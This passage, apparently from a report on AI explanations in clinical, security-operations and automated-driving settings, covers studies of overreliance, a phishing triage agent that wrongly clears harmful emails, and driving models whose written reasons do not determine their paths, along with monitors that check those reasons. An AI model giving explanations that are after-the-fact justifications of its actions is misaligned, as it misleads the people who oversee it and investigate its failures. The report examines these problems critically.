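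A track record on similar past patients has the same limits as any validation on a small group. If the model was right for 35 of 50 patients, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. Someone also has to decide which patients count as similar, and the hospital must know what those patients turned out to have, which it often doesn't learn after they go home. A track record also can't replace a list of the values behind the score, which might alert a doctor to the effect of a recent seizure.

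### From test cases to patients

All of these experiments used test cases. The clinicians couldn't examine the patient, ask a colleague, or wait an hour and repeat a blood test, and a wrong answer had no consequences. In practice a doctor may correct a mistaken first diagnosis by the next morning, so a fall in accuracy on test cases could overstate the harm to patients. It could also understate the harm, because clinicians at work are interrupted, tired, and have less time to check an explanation.

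The frequency of wrong advice was also artificial. Jabbour's biased model supplied half of the AI cases, and the model in the brain-scan trial was wrong on one scan in five. Clinicians who see mistakes that often stay alert for the next one, but those who have used a tool for months and found it nearly always right may stop reading its explanations. Researchers can't observe this in a single session, nor can they see whether people gradually learn which explanations to distrust.

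For some decisions, researchers have no correct answer to compare doctors' choices with. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient's next hour of treatment. They made some choices without AI, some with AI recommendations and some with explained recommendations. The experiment can measure how much a recommendation changes the dose, but nobody can know whether the patient would have recovered better on the new dose.

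Data from tools in live use can't isolate the effect of explanations on patients if everyone sees the same screen. The sepsis alerts at the two emergency departments in San Diego always list the model's top reasons, so any change in patients' outcomes reflects the alert and the reasons together. To separate the two effects, a hospital would have to remove the reasons from a random half of the alerts and compare patients' outcomes.

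Such a trial would have to be very large to detect an effect on deaths. If 10% of patients with an alert die, and good explanations would reduce this to 9.5%, the trial would need about 55,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need far fewer to find out whether explanations led to earlier antibiotics for patients who had sepsis, or fewer antibiotics for those who did not. Hospitals already record both outcomes, and the software could assign the two versions of the alert automatically.

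## What security analysts need explained and whether it helps them

Security analysts need to know what happened on a network more than how a model scored it. Much of the evidence they need to decide whether an alarm is real is in records outside the model's input, such as a list of the organisation's own machines. Few studies have measured whether explanations change analysts' decisions, and only one small experiment comes close to separating the effect of an explanation from the effect of the model's output.

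### From sensor to decision

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's networks and decides which alarms are real attacks. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues describe the usual path of an alarm in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*. Sensors record network traffic and computer activity. Detection software compares these records with known attack patterns or scores them with a model, then sends alarms to a central console. A junior analyst opens each alarm, gathers evidence, and either dismisses it or passes it to a senior colleague. If they dismiss a real attack, senior staff may not hear of it until much later.

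Most alarms are false, partly because attacks are rare. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, 100 of them part of an attack, and a detector flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the harmless events. It raises 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so 92% of its alarms are false. Organisations also tend to make detectors sensitive, because missing an intruder is usually worse than checking a false alarm.

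A detector can also identify behaviour correctly and still raise an alarm about something harmless. The centre that Kersten and colleagues studied dismisses alarms about harmless scans, minor breaches of company policy and failed attacks on internet-facing machines. Of the 178 real alarms they sampled there, 114 were for scans. Successful attacks were so rare that the researchers had to replay recorded ones through the sensors to have enough to study.

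*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alarms a day per security operations centre and reports that analysts ignore 62% of them.

### A scan that looks like an attack

For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese took six past alarms from a working security operations centre (SOC) in Europe. In one case, a machine inside the network probed other machines' ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections. It set off 15 alarms and left 2,034 log entries in four hours. The machine was running a scheduled scan with Nessus, a program that organisations use to look for their own weaknesses, but intruders also scan networks like this to find a way in.

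Suppose a model had raised the alarm and SHAP had produced this made-up ranking:

| Input | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Number of different ports contacted | +0.42 |
| Number of different machines contacted | +0.31 |
| Very short connections | +0.12 |
| Source inside the network | −0.05 |

The analyst can see from the ranking that the breadth of the connections triggered the alarm, not a malicious file or a known hostile address, and can look for a scan instead of reading 2,034 log entries. But an intruder who ran the same scan from a stolen laptop would produce the same four values and the same ranking. A counterfactual such as "with fewer than 50 ports, there would have been no alarm" would not distinguish the intruder either.

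To tell the two cases apart, the analyst has to find out what the machine is for and whether anyone had scheduled a scan. The centre's asset database, which lists machines and their roles, showed that the source was the scanner. All 12 analysts in the study correctly called the alarm harmless, and eight also gave the right reason, using the database and the scanner's identifier.

Showing the machine's role next to the alarm is safer than adding it to the model's inputs, since the analyst can still check the time and the targets against the schedule. As an input, the role would appear in the ranking, but the model might then give a low score to anything the scanner did, which would help an intruder who had taken over the scanner.

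Kersten and colleagues divide the evidence about an alarm into four kinds: its relevance to the network, the other alarms around it, the normal behavior of the internal machine, and signs of the attack itself. A ranking of the model's inputs helps mainly with the signs of the attack. In their earlier work, analysts who considered the four kinds in that order had 167% higher odds of classifying an alarm correctly. An analyst who is normally right 80% of the time would then be right about 91% of the time.

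### What the rules ask for afterwards

Analysts may have to justify a decision to the colleague on the next shift, a customer whose network they monitor, or a regulator. Moosmann and colleagues note that customers particularly want to know the reasons for a wrong decision. A very detailed answer could reveal the detection logic.

The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers energy suppliers, hospitals, many digital companies and other important organisations. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours that assesses the severity and impact, and later a final report that includes the likely root cause. The AI Act adds little to these duties because its recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. A model that sorts alarms would therefore normally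 fall outside the Act's high-risk duties.

In the United States, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework recommends that organisations establish the root cause of an incident and keep trustworthy records of the investigation. NIST's framework for managing AI risks lists explainability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Both are voluntary for private companies.

None of these rules requires anyone to explain why a model raised or dismissed an individual alarm. They require an account of what happened in an incident, and most alarms never lead to one. If a dismissed alarm turns out to have been the first sign of a breach, investigators will want to know why someone closed it, and the analyst's note may be the only record.

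Security analysts seem to consider whether a decision would withstand scrutiny from regulators, lawyers and auditors, as well as whether the AI was right. The University at Buffalo School of Management's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* reports this from 32 interviews by the doctoral student Raghvendra Singh. It is a news story that AI wrote and university staff edited, so it is weaker evidence than a full paper would be.

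### Correct decisions with the wrong reasons

Many analysts find it hard to justify their decisions well, even without AI. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, the 12 analysts had 30 minutes to classify the six alarms and write down their reasons, using their usual tools but no AI. They made the right decision in 60 of 72 cases (83%). They gave a written reason for 57 of those 60 decisions, and only 22 of the reasons (39%) were correct. The 39% figure does not measure the quality of AI explanations, because the analysts wrote the reasons themselves.

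Results varied widely between alarms. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed an alarm about software developers' traffic, but only one could say why it was harmless, and some said it had just felt normal. Nine gave the expected answer for a routine Windows connection check, and two of them explained it correctly. The paper lists this case as a false alarm but calls it a true one in a footnote, so its score is uncertain.

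Analysts often complained that information was missing, but nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or the asset database. The three who did best compared several log fields with the database. Neither confidence nor experience predicted good explanations, and someone with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest.

The marking was strict, and an analyst who repeated the name of the alarm or wrote that everything was normal got no credit. Moosmann and colleagues accept that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly. Even so, a colleague or auditor learns little from a poor note.

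AI could fill this gap by drafting the justification, but it could also hide the gap if analysts sign convincing paragraphs about alarms they don't understand.

### What analysts say they want

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 security operations centre staff and interviewed 24. Interviewees wanted a short summary, the suspicious signs, and the next step. They also wanted context from their own organisation, such as the importance of the machine or similar past incidents. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions during live work. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." Senior analysts who hunt for hidden intruders or write detection rules have more time and more use for the model's details.

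Rastogi and colleagues used the interviews to plot trust against the amount of explanation. Trust rose with a moderate amount and fell when there was too much. They based the curve on scores for what participants said about trust, so it does not show how much explanation improves decisions. Participants were also willing to accept outputs from less accurate models if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence, so giving analysts the explanations they ask for might increase overreliance.

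In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Most liked the models for writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They were used to worrying about false alarms, but expected missed attacks to become the bigger danger as people delegated more to AI. Models improved a great deal during the interviews, which ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some of the early complaints may be out of date.

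Singh's interviewees described another drawback. AI left them with fewer cases, but they had to work through the confidence scores and evidence that came with each one. Singh calls this "explanation load".

### The explanations that analysts did not open

Studies of what analysts do with explanations are much rarer than studies of what they want. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that little research exists on how confidence scores and similar signals affect analysts' decisions. Moosmann and colleagues searched 257 documents and found only one peer-reviewed study, with four participants, that had tested whether analysts could correctly explain their own decisions.

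Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, made an early attempt to measure analysts' behaviour in live work. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022, for a symposium of the security conference NDSS), they followed 11 analysts who checked files that a model had flagged. They added a SHAP chart of the ten inputs that had most influenced the model, and logged what the analysts did for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it.

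The model raised 2,834 alarms, and analysts judged 17 of them serious enough to investigate further. They opened an older explanation tool for two of the nine serious cases before the new chart was introduced, and opened the chart for two of the eight after. The paper reports that the chart did not improve accuracy, but two cases are far too few to show that. The study also measured whether analysts agreed with the model, which is different from whether they were right. The analysis left out the 2,817 alarms that analysts did not pursue, where a good explanation might have revealed a missed attack.

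Analysts rarely opened the explanation chart, and Nyre-Yu and colleagues give practical reasons. The chart was in a separate program, while most of the evidence analysts used was in their main one. Some had missed the training session. Their job did not include checking why one of several detectors had flagged a file, and looking at the file itself was often quicker. The people who maintained the model were more interested in explanations because they needed to find its mistakes.

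### When the AI clears a harmful email

The largest experiment is Bono (2025), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Microsoft's trial of its own product. The agent judges emails that employees have reported as phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Bono gave 167 security analysts 25 emails each. One group of 52 worked without AI, while another group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could open a short written rationale for each. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced some by changing verdicts and replacing their rationales with plausible ones.

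| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts correct without AI | Analysts correct with verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, agent right | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, agent right | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, agent wrongly flagged it | 52% | 46% |
| Harmful, agent wrongly cleared it | 83% | 54% |

The differences in the first and third rows could be due to chance. In the last row, analysts with the agent missed 46% of the harmful emails it had cleared, compared with 17% for analysts without it. Each analyst saw only one such email, so these percentages represent roughly 26 of 56 analysts and nine of 52, but the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.001).

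Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed email does. In each queue, the agent called 20 emails harmless, and one of them was harmful. Analysts with the agent judged about four more of the 19 harmless emails correctly, but they were 29 percentage points less likely to catch the harmful one. They therefore did worse overall if missing a harmful email is more than about 14 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one, which it could easily be if the email leads to a stolen password.

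The trial can't show how much of this was due to the rationale, because no group saw the verdict alone. The verdict was on the main screen, while the rationale was in a separate text file that analysts could ignore. Bono had also told them that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time, which gave them a good reason to agree without opening the rationale.

Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it clears, since analysts who see its verdicts mostly agree with them. If the agent does this and makes no mistakes, analysts find 6.5 times as many harmful emails per minute. Bono attributes 83% of that gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and rationales. But the analysts without AI caught most of the harmful emails the agent had wrongly cleared. A company could therefore have analysts check a random sample of cleared emails without showing them the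 verdicts.

### Comparing formats and choosing context

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways to present an AI recommendation. In the study, 12 analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alarms, four in each format. They were right 65% of the time with a confidence bar, 71% with a short text, 78% with a counterfactual, and 82% with a confidence bar and optional text.

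All participants received AI advice, but the confidence bar gave no reasons, so it is the closest any of these studies comes to showing the output alone. Compared with that baseline, the counterfactual added 13 percentage points and the combined format added 17. Text alone added six points, but this gain was not reported as significant. The comparison is imperfect because participants could hover over the confidence display to see how it would change with different data.

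Counterfactuals were also the slowest format, at 21.2 seconds per alarm compared with 16.7 for text, and people rated them the most demanding. Some of the less experienced participants accepted the text uncritically. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, does not give separate results for right and wrong recommendations. The gains could therefore come from people following good advice more often, as in several of the medical experiments.

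*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested a tool that selects the context an analyst is likely to need. Thirteen non-experts classified 65.4% of alarms correctly without the tool and 86.5% with it. SHAP explanations seem to have been available in every condition, which would mean the gain came from the context. This fits the network scan example, but professional analysts might gain less because they already know where to look for much of this information.

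### Assistants that gather the evidence

Language models can now look up that context. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where two doctoral students worked as analysts and built an assistant. When an alarm arrives, the assistant checks the reputation of the outside address, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, and identifies the machine and its owner. It then drafts a report, and the analyst makes the decision.

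Other analysts used the assistant voluntarily for the last four months and reused its output in more than 90% of the reports they wrote to close cases. Use rose sharply after the researchers made the evidence easier to verify, for instance by adding a screenshot of each lookup. The researchers estimate that the heaviest users saved 30% to 50% of their time, based on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took without the assistant.

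Unlike a SHAP chart, a screenshot of a lookup shows evidence about the alarm that the analyst can check without knowing how the model works. The evidence also contains names and details of internal machines, so Banstola and colleagues ran the model inside the university's network. Their study had no comparison group and did not measure whether the decisions were right. Copying a report into a closed case doesn't show that the analyst checked it carefully.

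Some systems also dismiss alarms themselves. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested one that uses the language model GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alarms. The system left 18.4% of the alarms for people to investigate, and 99.3% of those it dismissed were harmless, at a cost of about 11 cents per alarm. That works out to roughly 1,018 dismissed alarms, about seven of them attacks. No analyst would normally read the explanations for those seven, so the explanations would help only if someone audited a sample of the dismissals or went back to them after a breach.

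## Explaining automated driving to drivers, passengers and crash investigators

Explanations of automated driving must warn drivers when they need to take over, tell robotaxi passengers whether the car can handle the situation, and help crash investigators establish what the car detected, what it planned and who was in control. Simulator experiments suggest that giving drivers short reasons can help them learn a car's limits, though the experiments did not measure crashes on real roads. After a crash, legally required records show what the car did but rarely why.

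### Reasons that help a driver take over

A level 3 car asks the driver to take over when it approaches conditions it cannot handle. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what the car should tell the driver. Forty-five people in Japan used a simulated car that could not handle bends with a radius under 230 metres or visibility under 40 metres. The car sounded an alarm ten seconds before reaching either limit.

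Fifteen drivers heard only "take over". Another 15 also heard the cause, such as "thick fog". The remaining 15 heard the cause and then, after switching the automation back on, a ten-second message about why they had needed to take over. In the fog case, they heard that the car has trouble recognising lanes and vehicles when it cannot see more than 40 metres ahead.

After 13 drives, the researchers made the alarm fail before a sharp bend. The automation switched itself off about 1.5 seconds before the car would have hit the guardrail. Seven drivers crashed in the group that had heard only "take over", six in the group that had also heard the cause, and one in the group that had heard the full reason. In that last group, 12 of the 15 drivers took control before the automation switched off, compared with four and five in the other two groups.

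The full reason therefore helped drivers in an emergency where the car gave them no explanation. They had learned the car's limits earlier, when they had time to listen. But the groups were small, and a difference of six crashes to one could be chance (p ≈ 0.08 for those two groups alone). The drivers were aged 22 to 28, had nothing else to do in the car, and had only two limits to learn during the drives. A driver who has been reading email in a car with a dozen limits might do much worse.

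Explanations given during an emergency have had mixed results. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving*, gave 54 people three seconds' warning of dangers such as a vehicle stopped in dense fog. All saw a coloured light that showed how uncertain the system was, and some also saw a text such as "Dense fog area, visibility too low". Drivers who saw the text reacted faster and kept a longer time to collision, but they held their lane less steadily and rated the automation as less useful. The text appeared when the light turned red, before the takeover alarm, so some of the benefit probably came from the extra notice.

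*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) found almost the reverse with 64 drivers. Compared with a basic display, an explanatory display did not make them take over significantly faster, but their steering varied 58% less and they trusted the car more. The two experiments used different displays and takeover events. Designers have no good reason yet to expect an explanation to improve both reaction time and steering.

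The content of the message matters too. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) summarises a 2015 experiment in which people drove most safely when the car announced both what it was doing and why, and least safely when it announced only what it was doing. They preferred to hear only the reason, so drivers' preferences, like clinicians', are a poor guide to good explanations.

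A car might also override its driver, for example in immediate danger. Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving*, showed 46 people different text messages after such interventions. Messages that gave the reason led to better understanding and more appropriate reliance than messages about how control was divided between driver and car. However, people's opinion of the intervention depended mainly on the traffic situation and only slightly on the wording.

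### What passengers learn from a wrong explanation

Passengers don't have to take over the driving, so most experiments with them measure trust, comfort or understanding. In a simulator study, Du and colleagues gave 32 people rides in a car that explained its actions beforehand, explained them afterwards, asked for permission first, or explained nothing. People trusted the car more when the explanation came before the action, but they were no less anxious. Explanations given afterwards may still be useful even if they reassure nobody, since the drivers in Matsuo's experiment learned from them.

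Wrong explanations reduce confidence even when the driving is perfect. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of simulated drives in three versions that differed only in the explanation. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist, and the third also gave the wrong action, merging right. On a 0 to 10 scale, average confidence in the car's driving was 5.16 with accurate explanations, 3.68 with a wrong reason, and 2.84 when both action and reason were wrong.

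The drop surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the car drove identically each time, but it may be sensible. If the system that steers also produces the explanation, "cyclist" is evidence that the car has misidentified a pedestrian, and next time the mistake could affect the driving. If a separate program writes the explanation, the mistake may have nothing to do with the steering. Passengers usually can't tell which kind of explanation they are hearing.

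This creates a temptation to keep explanations vague. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested it with 39 people, who each took three simulated rides of about four minutes. On one ride the explanations used broad words such as "vehicle" and "road user", which hid any errors in what the car had recognised. The other two rides had detailed explanations, of which 5% or 50% exposed an error, such as a car that the system took for a van. None of the errors affected the driving. Passengers rated each ride on seven-point scales:

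| Explanations on the ride | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, errors hidden | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Detailed, 5% with an error | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Detailed, 50% with an error | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

People were as calm with detailed explanations that were nearly always right as with vague ones, and became anxious only when half of the explanations were visibly wrong. This evidence suggests that a company with a reliable car gains little by being vague. If the car is unreliable, vague explanations could keep passengers calmer by hiding the errors, which is a good reason for regulators not to judge explanations by how reassuring they are. Developers and remote operators still need the detailed explanations, which show where the car's recognition fails.

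Passengers also have questions that a fixed message doesn't cover. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Molaei, Robert and Banovic, 2025), 17 people asked more than 300 questions about videos of real drives, including crashes and near misses. They asked about the car's condition and abilities, and challenged its decisions. In a second study with 83 people, a written explanation followed by answers to questions improved understanding of the car's decisions compared with no explanation. It also worked better than answers alone, perhaps because people need some account of an event before they know what to ask. The participants believed that AI was driving the cars in the videos, but the drivers were human.

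*The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 270 people in which emotionally worded explanations did better than purely rational ones on several ratings, including trust. Emotional wording contains no information about whether the car is safe, so trust gained this way could easily be misplaced.

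### CW-Net: concepts that help to choose the path

Most of the explanations in these experiments were scripted. CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) instead takes its explanations from the software that drives a real car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues developed it at MIT and Motional, an American robotaxi company, and described it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), which *Nature* published in September 2026.

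CW-Net explains the car's planner, a neural network that decides where to drive. The planner condenses data from cameras and laser sensors into internal numbers. Its last stage, the reward layer, uses these numbers to rate possible paths, and the car follows the one with the best rating. CW-Net adds a layer, just before the reward layer, that converts the internal numbers into scores for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The reward layer has to use these scores to choose the path. A display in the car also shows the scores.

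Suppose the planner is choosing between driving on and stopping. A high score for "approaching stopped vehicle" makes the reward layer rate stopping above driving on. If an engineer set that score to zero and changed nothing else, the car might drive on. Deleting a heat map or a language model's commentary, by contrast, would not affect the car's behaviour. CW-Net is thus a concept bottleneck added to an existing driving planner.

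According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes and trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a senior author of the study who works at Motional, reports that CW-Net's driving performance differed by less than 1% from that of leading planners in the team's benchmarks. Because CW-Net imitates the original planner, its explanations are faithful only to the planner with the concept layer in place. If a company drove its cars with the original planner and used CW-Net only to explain the decisions, the explanations would again come from a separate model.

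### What the road tests showed

The researchers tested CW-Net in a Motional car with a safety driver, using an experimental planner that had known gaps. In one event, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's training data.

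In another event, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist. But the cyclist concept stayed below 1%. The planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup safety system had braked. After learning this, the driver became more careful around cyclists. Tomov adds that the car as a whole did detect the cyclist, but that the planner did not base its decisions on that information.

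In the remaining event, which involved parked vehicles, the team used a version of CW-Net whose concepts did not determine the path. Its explanation was therefore an ordinary post-hoc one, and the event is not evidence for the method's main advantage.

Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people. Participants' average agreement with a wrong account of the car's behaviour was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. MIT News reports that the *Nature* version has larger online studies based on real driving scenes from Las Vegas, in which explanations helped people better predict what the car would do.

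These results concern understanding and don't show that drivers took over sooner or had fewer collisions. The driver's extra caution around cyclists is a single observation. Someone who can predict a car's mistakes would plausibly supervise it better, and Matsuo's simulator results suggest the same, but nobody has tested this with CW-Net.

The concepts were also often wrong. Their precision in the preprint was 23%, so when the network reported a concept, that concept was present less than a quarter of the time. A wrong concept can still be a faithful explanation. The phantom vehicle, for example, did not exist, but it was the true reason the car stopped. Still, a driver who often sees false concepts may stop looking at the display. Low precision also raises the possibility that a score responds to something other than its label. For instance, the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" might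 rise whenever the road narrows. The words on the display would then mislead the driver, even though the score did affect the path.

CW-Net also explains only the planner, not the whole car. In the cyclist event, the backup system did the braking, which contradicts Tomov's statement that "if the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." The safety driver had to notice that a concept was missing and work out what that implied. An experienced tester can do this, but a passenger probably would not. A better display would also report which system had braked.

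Outsiders can check only part of this work because Kenny and colleagues withheld the network's weights and the driving videos, citing privacy and intellectual property. The preprint describes tests on a closed course and a private lot, but Tomov also mentions tests on public roads around Las Vegas.

### Cars that write out their reasoning

Many newer driving systems are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce both a path and a written reason for it. The text is easier to read than a list of concept scores and can mention anything in the scene. But *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that some of these models use the same visual information to compute the text and the path separately. The path then does not depend on the text, which may only justify a decision after the fact.

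One way to check a driving model's explanation is to compare the text with the model's path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) did this for scenes in which the text specified going left or right. For two versions of Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo, the stated direction gave almost no information about which side the path ended on. The text of another model, AutoVLA, matched its path far better.

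A stronger test is to change the text and see whether the path changes. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) did this by inserting, for the same scene, contradictory reasons that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The paths stayed nearly identical as long as the model had either the camera images or the car's recent motion. For Alpamayo 1.5, the inserted reasons had no measurable effect even when it had neither. The other model tested, OpenREAD, responded slightly, but only when it had no images.

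*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports a conflicting result from a benchmark called VLADriveBench, which found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning does shape its actions, while that of a model called ORION does not. VLADriveBench ran its models in a driving simulator and compared the text with changes in speed. Text might affect a car's speed more than its direction, which would reconcile this result with the left-right comparison, but not with *CausalDriveBench*, whose inserted reasons included emergency braking. For now, the same model passes one test of faithfulness and fails another, so a carmaker that quotes only the favourable result would be misleading people.

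The way developers obtain training texts may be part of the problem. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) uses a recording of a real drive to extract what the car did, for example that it slowed to a halt. It then prompts other AI models for reasons in the scene that fit this manoeuvre and keeps the most consistent one. The chosen reason may well be correct, but the method selects it to fit an action that has already happened. A model that learns from such examples could become good at finding plausible reasons for any path.

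*Drive the Thoughts* studies whether software could compare a car's written reasoning with its planned path while the car is moving, and flag contradictions. This is difficult because the text describes the scene ("yield to the pedestrian"), whereas the path is a list of coordinates. Such a monitor would catch a car that accelerated after reporting that it was yielding, but not a false reason that happened to fit the path. A crash investigator should therefore treat a log of written reasoning as a lead to check against the sensor data, not as proof of the cause.

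### What the required records contain

Investigators start with the event data recorder, a device that saves a few seconds of data when a car crashes, including the car's speed, whether the driver braked and whether seat belts were fastened. The European Union requires a recorder in all new cars. The United States does not, but it specifies what a recorder must save if a car has one. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, issued a rule that lengthens the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20. This is an improvement for automated cars, because a driver may have 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request, and a 5-second recording would miss the first half of the response.

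United Nations Regulation No. 157 governs automated lane keeping in countries that have adopted it, but the United States has not. If a driver ignores a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins stopping, though a severe fault can shorten the wait. Ten seconds is much longer than the three seconds in Huang's experiment. The regulation prescribes the warning signals but does not require the car to give the driver a reason for the request.

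It does require a second recorder for automated driving, which logs when the system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. For some events it also logs a broad cause, such as the driver's use of the steering wheel. Investigators can use the log to determine whether the person or the system was driving, which is often the first question about liability. UN negotiators have also drawn up a broader regulation on automated driving that requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough.

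| Record | What it contains | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking, seat belts and airbags around the crash | What the software detected or planned |
| UN recorder for automated driving | When the system was on, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres | Why the system chose a path |
| US crash report | Place, conditions, injuries, a written narrative | Details that the company claims are confidential |
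| The company's own logs | Can include video, detected objects, planned paths and software version | A general right of access for outsiders |

In the two puzzling incidents from the CW-Net tests, the event data recorder could show that the car braked, and the UN recorder could show that the automation was on. Only the company's logs could show that the planner had reacted to a phantom vehicle or overlooked a cyclist.

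The EU's AI Act does little to fill this gap. It lists vehicles among the products for which existing safety law takes priority, so the duties on transparency and human oversight that will apply to medical devices do not apply directly to cars. Instead, the European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new technical rules under vehicle law. Those rules could introduce an explanation duty for cars.

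Privacy law protects some of these records more than others. EU rules prohibit event data recorders from storing information that identifies the individual car or its owner. In the United States, a 2015 law makes the recorder's data the property of the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a legal ground such as a court order to retrieve it. That law does not cover everything a car uploads to its manufacturer. These uploads can be far more revealing, especially street video of people not involved in the crash.

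### What companies withhold

A 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The agency revised the order in June 2025 and gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes. It publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash.

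The software version and the narrative are the parts of a crash report that come closest to an explanation. Outsiders need the software version to tell whether an update fixed a fault or caused it. Without the narrative, they may know that a car hit a fixed object at low speed but not that, for example, it misjudged a gate. Tesla withheld the narratives when it reported crashes of its robotaxis in Austin in 2025, while its competitor Waymo let NHTSA publish them.

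A company can have a fair reason to protect a detailed technical account, and how far the law supports this depends on trade secret rules. But a short narrative of a collision contains nothing that would help a competitor copy a neural network. Waymo's practice is evidence that a robotaxi company can publish such narratives and stay in business. The case for withholding the software version is a little stronger, because competitors could use it to track the pace of development. However, a regulator could replace the version with a code that shows only whether two crashes involved the same one.

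NHTSA receives the full report even when the public does not. That protection fails if the report is incomplete, as it was after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Its staff had tried to show officials a video of the whole event, but internet problems interrupted it, and the staff did not describe the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate criminal case that year, it admitted submitting a false report and paid $500,000.

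An outside investigation that Cruise commissioned later found that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and that the car was programmed to pull over after such an impact. No one could have worked this out from the car's movements alone. An observer might have concluded that the car hadn't detected any collision, which would be a different fault needing a different fix. The episode also shows the risk of relying on a company's own summary, because the regulator needed the raw video and logs to learn that there was something to explain.

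Vehicle data was central to a lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Florida. A Tesla using Autopilot, a driver assistance system that requires constant supervision, ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for his phone. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have certain detailed data from the crash. The plaintiffs' expert then recovered data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the collision.

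Tesla denied that it had hidden the data deliberately. In August 2025 a federal jury found the company one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. The company said it would appeal. The jury had other evidence, including Tesla's marketing of Autopilot, so the verdict can't be attributed to the recovered data alone. The plaintiffs obtained that data only because the computer had survived the crash and they could pay a specialist to read it.

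## How explanations reveal patients' and other people's data

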